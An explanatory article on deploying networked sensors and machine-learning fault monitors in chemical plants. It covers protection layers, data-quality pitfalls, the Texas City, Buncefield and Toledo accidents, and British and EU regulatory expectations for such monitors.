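# Networked sensors and machine-learning monitoring in chemical plants: how to deploy them safely and show that they are safe

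## How a chemical plant is protected, and what networked sensors and learned models add

Chemical plants handle materials that can burn, explode or poison people. Engineers protect the plants with several successive safeguards, so that a serious accident can happen only if more than one fails. Most of these safeguards act only after a temperature or pressure has crossed a limit, and many plants are now adding equipment meant to warn sooner. Networked sensors, also called industrial Internet of Things (IoT) devices, measure quantities such as flow, vibration or gas concentration and send the readings over a digital network, often by radio. A learned model, which is software trained on data rather than programmed with rules by an engineer, then searches the readings for signs of a leak, corrosion, a failing pump or a reaction getting out of control. The sensors, the network, the model and the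 display or alarm that presents the model's output together form a monitor.

Participants in an October 2024 roundtable at the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) said machine learning was widely used to monitor processes and catch problems early, but much less used to control plants directly (IChemE, *The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation*, 2024). How much safety a monitor adds depends on the safeguards already in place.

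### A reactor that can lose its cooling

Suppose two chemicals combine in a stirred reactor and give off heat (an exothermic reaction). One enters slowly through a feed valve, and cooling water in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. The rate at which the reaction produces heat rises roughly exponentially with temperature, while the rate at which the jacket removes it rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between the vessel and the water. If the water stops, the vessel warms, which speeds up the reaction and warms the vessel even faster. According to Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a thermal runaway begins when the reaction generates heat faster than the surroundings remove it. The accompanying pressure can burst the vessel, though the temperature itself may do little harm.

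Suppose this reactor loses its cooling once in ten years on average, and people may die if nothing intervenes. That frequency is a conventional figure. *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a set of Purdue University training slides, uses it for both pump failure and control-loop failure.

Something similar happened at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, in December 2007, when a reactor burst during its 175th batch of a gasoline additive and killed four employees. Federal investigators at the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2009) thought a blocked water pipe or a failed valve had probably caused the cooling problem. They found that above 390°F, slightly hotter than normal production, a second, unwanted reaction began adding heat. The reactor exploded about ten minutes after the first report of a cooling problem.

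A layer of protection is one safeguard that can stop such a sequence by itself. A demand is an event that requires a safeguard to act, which here means every loss of cooling. A safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not work when a demand occurs. A safeguard with a PFD of 0.1 would fail to stop one loss of cooling in ten, on average.

The control system, the ordinary automation that keeps the process at its set points, responds first. When the vessel runs a little hot, it opens the cooling-water valve further. Purdue's slides allow a control loop a PFD of 0.1, but only if the loop played no part in starting the problem, and a table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) sets the same condition. The reactor may well not meet this condition, because if cooling stopped when the controller or its valve stuck, the same loop cannot also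 count as protection. HSE's guidance on control systems goes further and tells analysts to treat control-system failure as part of how the accident starts, at a rate no better than one in 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years.

The next layer is a high-temperature alarm and an operator who responds to it, for example by stopping the feed. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten. It accepts one in a hundred only where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them. According to the Purdue slides, even the one-in-ten figure requires a real alarm rather than just a number on a display, someone always present to hear it, a procedure and training for that person, and about 20 minutes before conditions become hazardous. The operators at T2 had about half that time. With a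 reactor as fast as theirs, operators may provide too little protection to count as a layer, however good they are, and an earlier warning would be most useful in plants like that.

If the operator does not act in time, the safety instrumented system (SIS) should. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the control system, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. On the reactor, this automatic action, called a trip, would shut the feed valve and open an emergency water supply. Engineers grade each safety function with a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, as defined in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. For functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year, SIL 1 means a PFD between 0.01 and 0.1, and each higher level is ten times stricter. A SIL 1 trip on the reactor would therefore fail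 to respond to a loss of cooling between once in a hundred years and once in a thousand years.

The grade applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve, and HSE notes that valves and other actuators are often the least reliable part. In the reactor's trip, emergency cooling is less dependable than shutting the feed valve. A spring can shut the valve when the power fails, but emergency cooling needs water and perhaps electricity, and the loss of either may be what stopped the normal cooling. A single fault that disables two or more safeguards counted as separate is called a common-cause failure, and it is the usual reason a plant has fewer layers of protection than its drawings suggest.

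The last layer is a relief valve or a bursting disc, which opens under excess pressure and vents the vessel. AIChE's table uses a PFD of 0.01 for a relief valve, assuming it is adequately designed and properly maintained, while the values it collects from the literature range from 0.1 to 0.00001. An adequate design includes sufficient size, because a valve that is too small for a runaway reaction may not prevent an explosion even if it opens every time. In November 2024 a batch reactor exploded at the Givaudan Sense Colour plant in Louisville, Kentucky, and killed two workers. Safety+Health's *Fatal blast leads to call for better awareness of equipment limitations* reported from CSB's investigation that the reactor's relief system needed to be four times larger.

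The monitor can detect a problem before the alarm does. It might show days in advance that the cooling pump is wearing out, so that staff can prevent the loss of cooling. Or it might detect a failing water supply while the vessel is still at its normal temperature, giving the operator twenty minutes to respond instead of ten. But it can also do harm. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering body, points out that an AI component outside the safety system may increase the number of demands on that system. This could happen, for example, if an operator's response to a false warning upset a healthy reactor.

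### The path of one reading

Suppose the flow of cooling water has dropped by a fifth, and follow that fact towards the operator.

HSE advises measuring a failure as directly as possible. To detect a loss of cooling, for example, it advises measuring the water flow rather than relying on a signal that the pump has stopped. A pump can keep running against a blocked pipe, and the pump signal would miss that failure. A flow meter can also mislead. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022), which draws on experience at a Canadian refinery, describes how fouling or cold can plug pressure taps, the small openings through which an instrument senses the process. Many flow meters calculate flow from a pressure difference, so a plugged tap can leave the reading stuck at an earlier, normal value. If the monitor and the trip share that meter, neither will detect the drop in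 flow.

The reading then travels by radio to a gateway, a box that collects messages from many sensors and passes them to the plant's network. Battery-powered sensors report at intervals to save energy, so the newest reading may already be old. Messages also get lost, and software often fills the gap with the last good value, which makes a dead sensor look like a working one with a steady reading. A broken connection is easier to detect with older wired sensors that use the common 4–20 milliamp loop, because the lowest valid reading still sends 4 milliamps, while a broken wire carries no current.

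The gateway sends the reading to a data store called a historian. To save space, historians commonly discard readings that lie near a straight line and keep the turning points. Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems*, tested this method on simulated signals at Saudi Aramco. It reduced a temperature record from 1,000 points to 32 with little loss of shape, but overly aggressive compression missed 35% of short-lived anomalies. The historian also draws lines between the points it kept. The trade magazine Control Global describes a team that found a ramp in its data while looking for a root cause. The ramp disappeared when the team requested only stored readings.

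Siang and colleagues describe several more hazards at this stage. Many plants have switched off data compression as storage became cheap, so a training set that spans many years may have coarse early data and fine recent data. A label that suggests a raw measurement may belong to a calculated value that somebody filtered or clipped. Clocks on equipment from different vendors may show different times, which matters on the reactor because an analyst can't tell what failed first without knowing whether the flow fell before or after the temperature rose.

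The learned model can be wrong even when its inputs are perfect. Conditions drift as feedstock changes, heat-transfer surfaces foul and pumps are replaced, so live data stop resembling the training data. Automatic control causes a less obvious problem. The controller opens the cooling-water valve whenever the vessel runs hot, so the records contain high water flow alongside high temperature. A model fitted to them without any chemical engineering could predict that cooling water heats the reactor. Siang and colleagues illustrate the same reversal with a distillation column, where the raw data suggest that a corrective action makes the product less pure.

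The screen comes last. A warning on a page that nobody has open does not meet the conditions for an alarm. If the model or the link stops, the display may keep showing the last normal result as if it were current, unless it was designed to show the result's age.

### How the model flags a fault

Most plants have long records of normal running and very few of faults, so the usual method is to train a detector on the normal records alone. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a test bed since the 1990s. One of the five fits a separate linear equation for each variable to predict that variable from all the others. For example, the reactor's feed rate, valve position and temperatures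 might together imply a water flow of 50 cubic metres an hour while the meter reads 40. That reading is abnormal in this combination, but an alarm set on flow alone would not go off because 40 may be an ordinary flow on a quiet day.

Other detectors do much the same with more machinery. An autoencoder, for example, is a neural network that squeezes all the readings into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly. In either case the software ends up with a predicted value for each reading, and can add up the squared gaps between prediction and measurement:

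e = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

where x is a measurement, scaled so that every sensor counts equally, and x̂ is the model's prediction of it. The alarm sounds when e exceeds a threshold. Ammar Khodja and colleagues set theirs at the mean error on fault-free data plus three standard deviations. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 0.13% of normal readings would still cross that line. At one reading every three minutes, the rate in the simulated data, that makes two spurious crossings every three days. Real errors seldom follow a bell curve, and neighbouring readings tend to go wrong together, so a plant has to count its own crossings and not trust the formula.

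A threshold crossing when no fault is present is a false alarm. A missed detection occurs when the monitor reports normal operation while a fault is present. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues, 2025) notes that a detector tuned to catch more faults tends to raise more false alarms. On the reactor, a missed detection while the cooling is failing is a failure on demand. A false alarm takes some of the operator's time, and a run of them makes the operator trust the next one less.

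An anomaly detector can at best rank the sensors by how much each contributed to the error, which does not identify the fault. Ammar Khodja and colleagues simulated a fault in which the reactor's cooling water arrived at the wrong temperature, and the cooling-water flow ranked highest. They consider this a good match. It is close, and useful to a maintenance crew, but the flow was presumably changing because the controller was compensating for the water temperature. If so, a technician sent to inspect the flow valve would have found it working properly.

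Naming the fault requires a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, such as "valve sticking" or "water too warm", to assign one of those labels to new data. The same researchers trained classifiers on 20 simulated faults. A classifier can give the operator something to act on, but an ordinary one will assign one of its existing labels even to a new kind of fault, possibly with high confidence. It also needs labelled data, which the researchers note that real pilot plants typically lack. An anomaly detector is more likely to catch a fault that nobody foresaw.

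Monitors often include a third kind of model, the soft sensor, which estimates a quantity that no instrument measures directly or often enough. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) describes a typical case, in which the plant measures a product quality perhaps once every 30 minutes. Engineers fit a model that estimates the quality between measurements from temperatures, flows and pressures, which are measured continuously. For the reactor, the most useful quantity to estimate would be the amount of unreacted feed in the vessel, since that feed would react and release heat in a runaway. Plants commonly correct the estimate with each laboratory result by subtracting a smoothed version of the latest error, but the correction can be wrong if someone records the sampling time inaccurately.

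A soft sensor is hard to reconcile with HSE's advice to measure directly, and it inherits the faults of all its inputs. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) reports that when estimates become poor, engineers first look for failed sensors, transmission problems, outliers, shutdowns and plant upsets. Poor estimates during an upset are a particular concern because that is when the operator would most want to know how much unreacted feed is in the reactor.

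### Why a learned model is hard to vouch for

The reactor's trip is easy to check, at least in principle. Before anyone builds it, an engineer specifies that the feed valve must close within a stated number of seconds when the temperature passes a stated limit. Others then test the sensor, the logic and the valve against that requirement. Nobody can write an equally exact requirement for the learned model. Engineers can state a goal, such as "detect failing cooling", but training produces the rule that the model applies. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, call this an "indirect implementation of specification". As IET observes, the rule may bear little resemblance to how people think about the problem, which makes it hard to spot a missing case or explain a particular output.

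Conventional specifications have gaps too. IET's example is the rule that no vehicle shall pass a red traffic light, which doesn't account for a broken signal or a police officer waving traffic through. But a reviewer can read that rule and think of these exceptions, whereas a neural network contains no comparable written rule to review.

Testing could make up for the missing specification if there were enough failures to test on. If the reactor loses cooling once in ten years, two decades of its records would contain about two such failures, and no owner will let a production reactor run away to collect more data. Pooling records from across the industry would help only a little. A 2002 CSB study identified 167 reactive chemical accidents over two decades, and few of them can have involved this reaction in a vessel like this one.

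The remaining sources of data are staged faults and simulations. *Grounded Well-Condition Anomaly Detection on the Volve Field* (2026) reports that most public data sets for fault diagnosis come from test rigs where faults were induced deliberately. Simulated plants behave more predictably than real ones. Arweiler and colleagues had excellent results with their methods on simulated data from the Tennessee Eastman process, but the same methods did very poorly in preliminary tests on a real laboratory distillation plant. The IET thinks it unlikely that testing alone can demonstrate the failure rates that safety standards require, and expects that other kinds of argument will also be needed.

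One response is to leave the conventional layers unchanged, so that the trip still works if the monitor misses a fault. This is enough as long as the owner doesn't rely on the monitor for safety. Once someone proposes to rely on it, for instance to justify inspecting pumps less often or to count it as a protection layer, someone has to write a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Myklebust and colleagues, who consider IEC 61508 somewhat outdated for AI, recommend safety cases for learned systems and compare making one to arguing in a court of law.

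## Accidents in which monitoring failed

An operator can stop an accident only if a warning arrives in time and makes sense. In 2005, false level readings let a distillation tower overflow at a refinery in Texas City, Texas, and a petrol tank overflow at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England. In 2022, operators at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, received thousands of alarms in a day and did not understand what the important ones meant. These were oil sites, but chemical plants use the same kinds of gauges, alarms and control screens. The equipment that failed was conventional, but the investigators recovered enough data to examine what a machine-learning model would have detected in it.

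### Wrong readings

On 23 March 2005, BP was restarting part of the Texas City refinery after a month of maintenance. Operators pumped flammable hydrocarbons into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without drawing any off. The tower overflowed through its relief valves into an old vent stack, which sprayed the liquid into the air, where its vapour exploded. According to the CSB, the accident killed 15 people, all of them in or near office trailers that BP had placed close by, and injured 180 others.

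The tower had a level gauge, but it covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, and it worked by buoyancy. A weight hung in the liquid, and the instrument sensed how much of the weight the liquid supported. Once liquid covered the weight completely, adding more made no difference, and the reading depended only on the liquid's density. CSB tested the gauge afterwards and found that, when fully covered, it would read 100% in a liquid with a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705. In a lighter liquid the reading drops in proportion:

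reading ≈ 100% × (specific gravity ÷ 0.705)

Hydrocarbons become less dense as they warm, so heating the tower lowered the level reading while the actual level rose. At 300°F, the temperature at the base of the tower when it overflowed, the specific gravity was about 0.55. At that specific gravity the formula gives 78%, which is what the control screen showed.

| Time | Level on the screen | True level |
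|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet (93%) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet (88%) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet (80%) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet (78%) | 158 feet |

The operator expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, so the reading looked right. A separate high-level switch should have triggered an alarm, but worn and misaligned parts had probably jammed it, and the operator took the absence of its alarm as confirmation of the reading. The gauge's own alarm worked and had been on since 3:09 that morning, but nobody was concerned because crews routinely filled the tower past that point. The sight glass for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to read for years.

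Staff knew about much of this. They had reported the gauge as faulty before the start-up, but supervisors put off the repair because the schedule was too tight. The data sheet needed to calibrate the gauge dated from 1975, when the tower served a different process, and technicians didn't normally see the sheet. Maintenance workers said that repairs to the switch had never been completed, although the records showed the jobs as closed. A 1993 hazard review had counted the level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling, but the refinery never put them on its list of critical instruments, so they were poorly maintained. A plant could easily repeat that mistake with a machine-learning monitor by counting it as a safeguard in one document but maintaining it like office software.

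Earlier start-ups had given plenty of warning. The CSB examined control-system records of 19 start-ups over five years, ending with the fatal one. In 15 of them the liquid rose above the range of the gauge, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. Level and pressure both stayed within limits in only one start-up. Operators ran the level high because too little liquid could damage a furnace, a risk they understood much better than overfilling. The records were available to managers, but engineers and supervisors said they had not known about the deviations, and nobody investigated any of the earlier start-ups.

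A learned model would also have trained on those records of past start-ups. It would probably have treated a level reading near or above 100% as normal, because the crews usually worked that way. It could not have learned to recognize 60 or 100 feet of liquid, because the gauge could not record levels that high.

Comparing the flow in with the flow out would have worked much better, and it requires no training data. At 10:10 a.m. the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The second figure was also wrong, because the outlet valve was shut and probably nothing was leaving. Even with that error, the readings implied that the tower was gaining 15,900 barrels a day, enough to raise its level by about 30 feet an hour. (This assumes that no product left by the top, which seems reasonable while the liquid there was still cold enough to condense the vapour.)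 A falling level reading when the level should be rising that fast suggests a bad instrument or a leak, and either is a reason to stop pumping.

It would also have come early enough. The operator started opening the outlet valve at 12:42 p.m., but by then the liquid stood at 140 feet. Opening the valve would have been the right action two hours earlier, but now it contributed to the overflow. The hot liquid leaving the bottom passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed, so the contents of the tower expanded faster and spilled over the top.

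The CSB recommended that the refinery fit its distillation towers with several level indicators and automatic controls to prevent overfilling, and that its control screens clearly show the balance between what enters and what leaves a tower. It also recommended that the refinery repair faulty equipment before starting a unit, and keep a database of tests and repairs to identify instruments that kept failing.

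Such a database might have prevented the fire at Buncefield, where the gauge failed in a simpler way. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912, which could hold six million litres of petrol. At 3:05 a.m. the level on the screen stopped rising, although petrol was still flowing in. The tank's three level alarms all depended on the stuck gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch should have closed the pipeline valves and raised its own alarm, but its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The contractor who installed the switch seems to have thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, and nobody fitted one. Petrol began to spill from the tank roof by 5:37 a.m., and the vapour exploded just after six. This account comes from *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, through which HSE and the Environment Agency jointly regulated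 major accident hazards in England and Wales.

The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. It happened on a Sunday morning, when the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet, and might have killed people at a busier time. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, the regulators secured convictions against five companies, which the courts ordered to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

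The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors could often free it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called the contractor. *The Buncefield Incident* (2013) explains that these visits achieved little because the gauge was working each time the engineer left, so the problem appeared to be solved. Supervisors did not always log the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. The paper found no effective system for logging faults in the control room and no sign that anyone had considered replacing the gauge's drive unit.

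Staff also knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but the site kept using the tank without a replacement until July. The COMAH Competent Authority concluded that the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable. Nobody in management considered the two problems together. The Authority called on companies to monitor the reliability of safety-critical equipment. It also said that the site should have put the new switches, and any changes to how staff tested them, through a formal management-of-change review (a safety check before altering equipment).

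A learned model that received only the gauge reading could have done little. A flat level is normal when no fuel is arriving, or when road tankers are drawing fuel off as fast as it comes in. To tell a stuck gauge from an idle tank, software needs the flow rate in the pipeline, and the depot's supervisors had no access to that figure for this line. With it, the check is easy. The pipeline was delivering 550 cubic metres an hour until shortly before the explosion. If all of it went into Tank 912, about 1,400 cubic metres arrived between the moment the gauge stuck and the moment the tank overflowed, close to a quarter of the tank's capacity, while the screen showed no change. Later versions of the depot's gauging system could already raise an alarm when level and filling data disagreed. Buncefield lacked a data connection and a software upgrade, and machine learning would have been an indirect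 substitute for either.

Monitoring software is more likely to have helped in the three months before the accident. Investigators later reconstructed the gauge's history from shift logs, service reports and the gauging system's stored data. Software that searched the same data for flat readings during deliveries could have counted the gauge's failures before the accident. A machine-learning model might do this well across hundreds of instruments if someone first labelled the known failures. Without labels, a model trained on those months could have learned to treat a weekly flat line as normal. A count also helps only if somebody has to act on it. At Texas City, BP started the unit even though there was already a work order for the faulty gauge.

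### Too many alarms

On 20 September 2022, two brothers who worked at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo died in a flash fire. The CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) traces the accident to the previous evening and to a level instrument that was working as designed.

During a maintenance shutdown that summer, the refinery had replaced the gauge that measured the water at the bottom of a drum of naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol. Water would spill into the naphtha outlet at a reading of 100% on the old gauge but 69% on the new one, and nobody told the operators. The night before the fire, an operator partly closed the valve that drained the water. The reading climbed to 69% and stopped there, because the water was now leaving with the naphtha. The water upset equipment downstream, a relief valve began to open and shut violently, and by 8:12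 a.m. the vibration had broken a pipe. The refinery shut down one unit and bypassed another, and spent the rest of the day trying to steady the unit that distilled its crude oil.

The operators' console recorded 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. A common rule of thumb is that one person can deal with about ten alarms in ten minutes. During the evening shift before the fire, the console received between 24 and 281 in every ten-minute period.

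At 5:41 p.m. an operator opened a valve to relieve an overfull drum, which sent liquid naphtha into a tower that was handling only gas at the time. The naphtha filled the tower and ran through the open bypass into another drum, which supplied fuel gas to the refinery's furnaces and boilers and was not supposed to hold liquid. While the tower was filling, an operator temporarily hid its two high-level alarms, using a standard function for silencing alarms that keep repeating. The high-level alarm on the fuel gas drum sounded at 6:10 p.m. It was colour-coded as high priority, and the refinery's hazard analysis counted it, together with the operator's response, as a safeguard. Seven minutes later, after 55 roughly simultaneous demands for attention on the same screen, the operator radioed the workers outside.

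The workers tried to drain the drum. When they opened a small valve at one of its level instruments, the reading fell to zero, making it look as if the drum was emptying when it was not. The brothers then released naphtha from a larger valve directly onto the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46 p.m. The control room took until 7:04 p.m. to realise where the liquid was coming from and close the valve.

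In the 75 minutes before the fire, the most frequent alarm on the console pointed to the source. It warned of high flow into the fuel gas drum from the bypassed unit, and at 6:30 p.m. it sounded 22 times in one minute. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and thought the operators may have been too overwhelmed to work out why it kept repeating.

The refinery had a similar incident earlier, in 2019. After a loss of steam, operators opened the same valve for the same reason, and naphtha flowed into the same drum by the same route. One level instrument on the drum read 100% while another stuck at roughly 65%. That time the workers drained the liquid safely. The refinery investigated by asking "why" repeatedly until it traced the incident to a blockage elsewhere in the plant. Both of the resulting actions dealt with the blockage, and neither addressed the open path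 into the drum or the conflicting level readings. CSB considers that a missed chance to prevent the deaths, and I mostly agree, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

 

CSB recommended engineered controls against overfilling that do not rely solely on people, clearer authority for employees to stop unsafe work, and better control of alarm floods. It also asked the International Society of Automation, whose alarm standard many plants follow, to set targets for single floods, since a monthly average can hide a severe flood on one day. The alarm recommendation to the refinery is now closed. CSB reports that the new owner measures alarm floods daily as well as monthly, and reviews each time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. BP had operated both the Toledo and Texas City refineries, and CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025)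 draws on the Toledo findings in its review of the Texas City explosion.

A learned model probably would not have helped on the afternoon of the fire. An anomaly detector flags departures from normal operation, and much of the refinery was already running abnormally. The detector would have correctly added one more alarm to a screen that was receiving one every few seconds. A classifier could in principle have identified the fault, but the refinery had only one earlier example to train it on. CSB suggests simpler remedies, such as a short delay before an alarm sounds, or a rule that a reading must return well within its limit before the same alarm can sound again. Six alarms accounted for nearly half of the total in the last 75 minutes, so limiting repeats would have prevented many unnecessary alarms.

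There was a better chance to detect the problem the previous evening, when the level rose and then held steady at 69%. The water drain was partly closed, so if water was still arriving, it had to be going somewhere else. A water balance might have revealed this hours before the first relief valve opened, even though the steady level looked like good control. A learned model might have missed it because of an ordinary kind of drift, caused by routine maintenance. The new gauge had been in service for only about six weeks, so most of the model's training data would have come from the old gauge, on which 69% was harmless.

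### Missing readings

Sometimes the instrument was right, or could have been, but the information did not reach the person who needed it. At Texas City, the flows into and out of the tower appeared on different screens. The control system did not calculate the difference between them, and the start-up procedure did not require the operator to do so.

British investigators had found the same weakness a decade earlier. In July 1994, a distillation tower overfilled at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and explosions and a fire followed. According to CSB, the control screens showed the plant in separate sections with no overview. The system did not calculate what was accumulating in the plant, and the operators did not know how to calculate it themselves. In 1997, HSE recommended that control systems include an overview of the process and, where appropriate, a summary of what enters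 and leaves. Eight years later, the control system for this unit at Texas City still had neither.

Buncefield's supervisors had one screen for the gauging system and could see only one tank fully at a time. On the night of the fire, the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. The supervisors also seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. The COMAH Competent Authority attributes this confusion partly to the overlapping windows and partly to poor shift handovers.

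At Toledo, a gas detector near the fuel gas drum showed at 6:39 p.m., seven minutes before the fire, that the vapour around it had reached a flammable concentration. The horn sounded outside and could be heard in the background of a radio call a minute later. But a configuration error had disabled the alarm in the control room. The reading was still available there to anyone who looked for it during the alarm flood.

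A learned model has an advantage here because it can read every connected instrument at once, whichever window is open on the operator's screen. Software monitoring the Toledo detector could have raised its own warning even though the ordinary alarm was disabled. A simple routine that compared each detector's reading with the state of its alarm could have done the same, and a test of the whole path from the detector to the control room should have exposed the error beforehand. At Buncefield, software could have read the data whichever window was in front, but it would still have lacked the pipeline flow.

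A model can't make up for a missing measurement unless other measurements imply it. The Texas City tower had no level instrument above nine feet. The flows implied the level well enough to show the danger, and an engineer could have built a soft sensor from them. CSB still asked for more level indicators, which seems the right priority because the outflow meter was reading 4,100 barrels a day through a closed valve, and an estimate based on that meter would have been wrong too. On the example reactor, a second flow meter on the cooling water, with its own connection to the pipe, would probably be a better first purchase than a model that infers the flow from the other measurements.

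### What the record can show about learned monitors

These investigations concern floats, switches, gauges, screens and the people who maintained them. They give no failure rate for machine-learning monitors, and finding few or no accidents blamed on such monitors would not show that the rate is low.

Few learned models have been able to cause an accident, since plants mostly use them for monitoring rather than direct control. Where a conventional trip backs up the model, a missed detection usually leads to a shutdown and some lost production. The CSB investigates accidental releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage, so it would never investigate a miss that the trip caught. A database compiled from news stories and official investigations would also omit these misses.

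A clean accident record proves little about a monitor. Suppose that fifty reactors like the one in the running example each use a learned monitor for two years. Each reactor loses cooling once in ten years on average, so the group would see about ten losses of cooling. Suppose also that the monitor misses half of them, and that the only other protection is a trip that fails one time in ten, the worst that SIL 1 allows. Each loss of cooling then has a 5% chance of ending in a runaway, so the chance that the whole group has no runaways in the two years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

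Near-misses would be more informative than accidents because there are more of them, but they have to be written down. The people using the Buncefield gauge could see it stick, but many of those occasions never reached the defect log. Texas City had years of start-up data that nobody reviewed. A missed detection is harder to notice than a stuck gauge because the operator sees only a screen showing normal operation. If the pump fails and the trip works, the maintenance report will probably list the pump as the cause, and nobody will ask why the monitor didn't raise an alarm.

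A plant can find some of these cases itself by checking, after every trip and every repair to equipment that the monitor covers, what the monitor was showing in the hours before. To do this, the plant needs to have stored the model's inputs and outputs and to know which version was running. Without those records, an investigator could not tell whether the monitor missed the fault or never received the data.

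## What regulators now expect

In Britain, the United States and Japan, a plant owner doesn't need a licence for the machine-learning model in a monitor, but must still justify adding it, because laws on major hazards cover changes to a plant regardless of the technology. The European Union also has rules for AI itself, which from August 2028 will apply to some models that perform a safety function in pressure equipment or in equipment for explosive atmospheres.

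### Great Britain

The Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974 sets goals and leaves employers to choose how to meet them. Employers must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under British case law, they may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

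Suppose the reactor's existing safeguards limit runaways to one in 1,000 years, and a runaway would kill two people. A monitor that prevented half of the runaways would save an average of one life per 1,000 years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly the figure the British government uses, the benefit is £2,000 a year. The law sets no fixed ratio for gross disproportion, but analysts often use factors of up to ten, so the owner might have to spend up to £20,000 a year on the monitor. This figure depends almost entirely on the claim that the monitor prevents half of the runaways, which is the hardest part to prove.

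Sites with large quantities of dangerous substances must also follow the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015. Upper-tier sites, which hold the largest quantities, must send the regulator a safety report. In it, the operator must demonstrate, among other things, that the plant's design, operation and maintenance are adequately safe and reliable. The operator must review the report at least every five years, and sooner if a change could significantly affect the risk of a major accident. A monitor that only gives staff extra information may need no more than an ordinary management-of-change review. If the owner uses the monitor to justify inspecting the cooling pump less often, the safety report probably has to change too, because the owner is reducing an existing precaution and has to show that the risk does not rise.

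HSE applies existing health and safety law to AI. Its current statement requires a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, and controls that reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The assessment should cover cyber threats, on which national cyber agencies have published separate guidance. The earlier version of the statement, dated 31 December 2025, already included these duties. The newer version adds a plan to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI. It also lists completed research on AI in process safety, supported by the government's AI Security Institute, and a study of how relying on software for some of their thinking affects people's performance in major-hazard industries.

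Until that guidance appears, a British owner has a clear duty but no official benchmark for how much evidence is enough. The usual risk assessment methods may not fill the gap. Chambers (2025), in HSE slides that do not necessarily reflect the regulator's policy, argued that two standard methods miss risks specific to AI, such as dependence on training data and drift. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team asks what would happen if a quantity such as flow or temperature departed from its intended value. The other is failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), which lists how each component can fail and how serious the result would be.

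A HAZOP team can work out whether the trip would still work if the monitor showed normal operation while the cooling water was failing. But the team can't tell from the plant drawings how often the monitor would fail this way, or which conditions would cause it to. Decades of failure records help answer those questions for a valve, but a newly trained model has none.

### European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) is usually called Seveso III, after the Italian town where a runaway reaction released dioxin in 1976. COMAH is the British version, so the two safety reports work in much the same way. Operators must be able to prove to the authorities at any time that they have taken all necessary measures. Their safety management system must cover alarm management and take account of the best available practice in monitoring and control. Before making a change that could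 significantly affect major-accident hazards, an operator must update the safety report and inform the authority.

The AI Act of 2024 adds separate duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. An AI system in a chemical plant is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws (or is itself such a product) and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. These laws include the directives on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres (ATEX).

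*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for efficiency, convenience or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, before the amendment, but their interpretation of the definition is much the same. Applied to the reactor, they suggest the following.

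| What the model does | Is it a safety component? |
|---|---|
| Predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown | Yes, this is one of the Commission's own examples |
| Warns the operator that cooling is failing | Probably, if the supplier intends it to prevent harm |
| Predicts pump wear so that staff can plan repairs | Probably, if a worn pump could lead to injury |
| Adjusts the feed rate to increase yield | Only if a wrong output would endanger someone |

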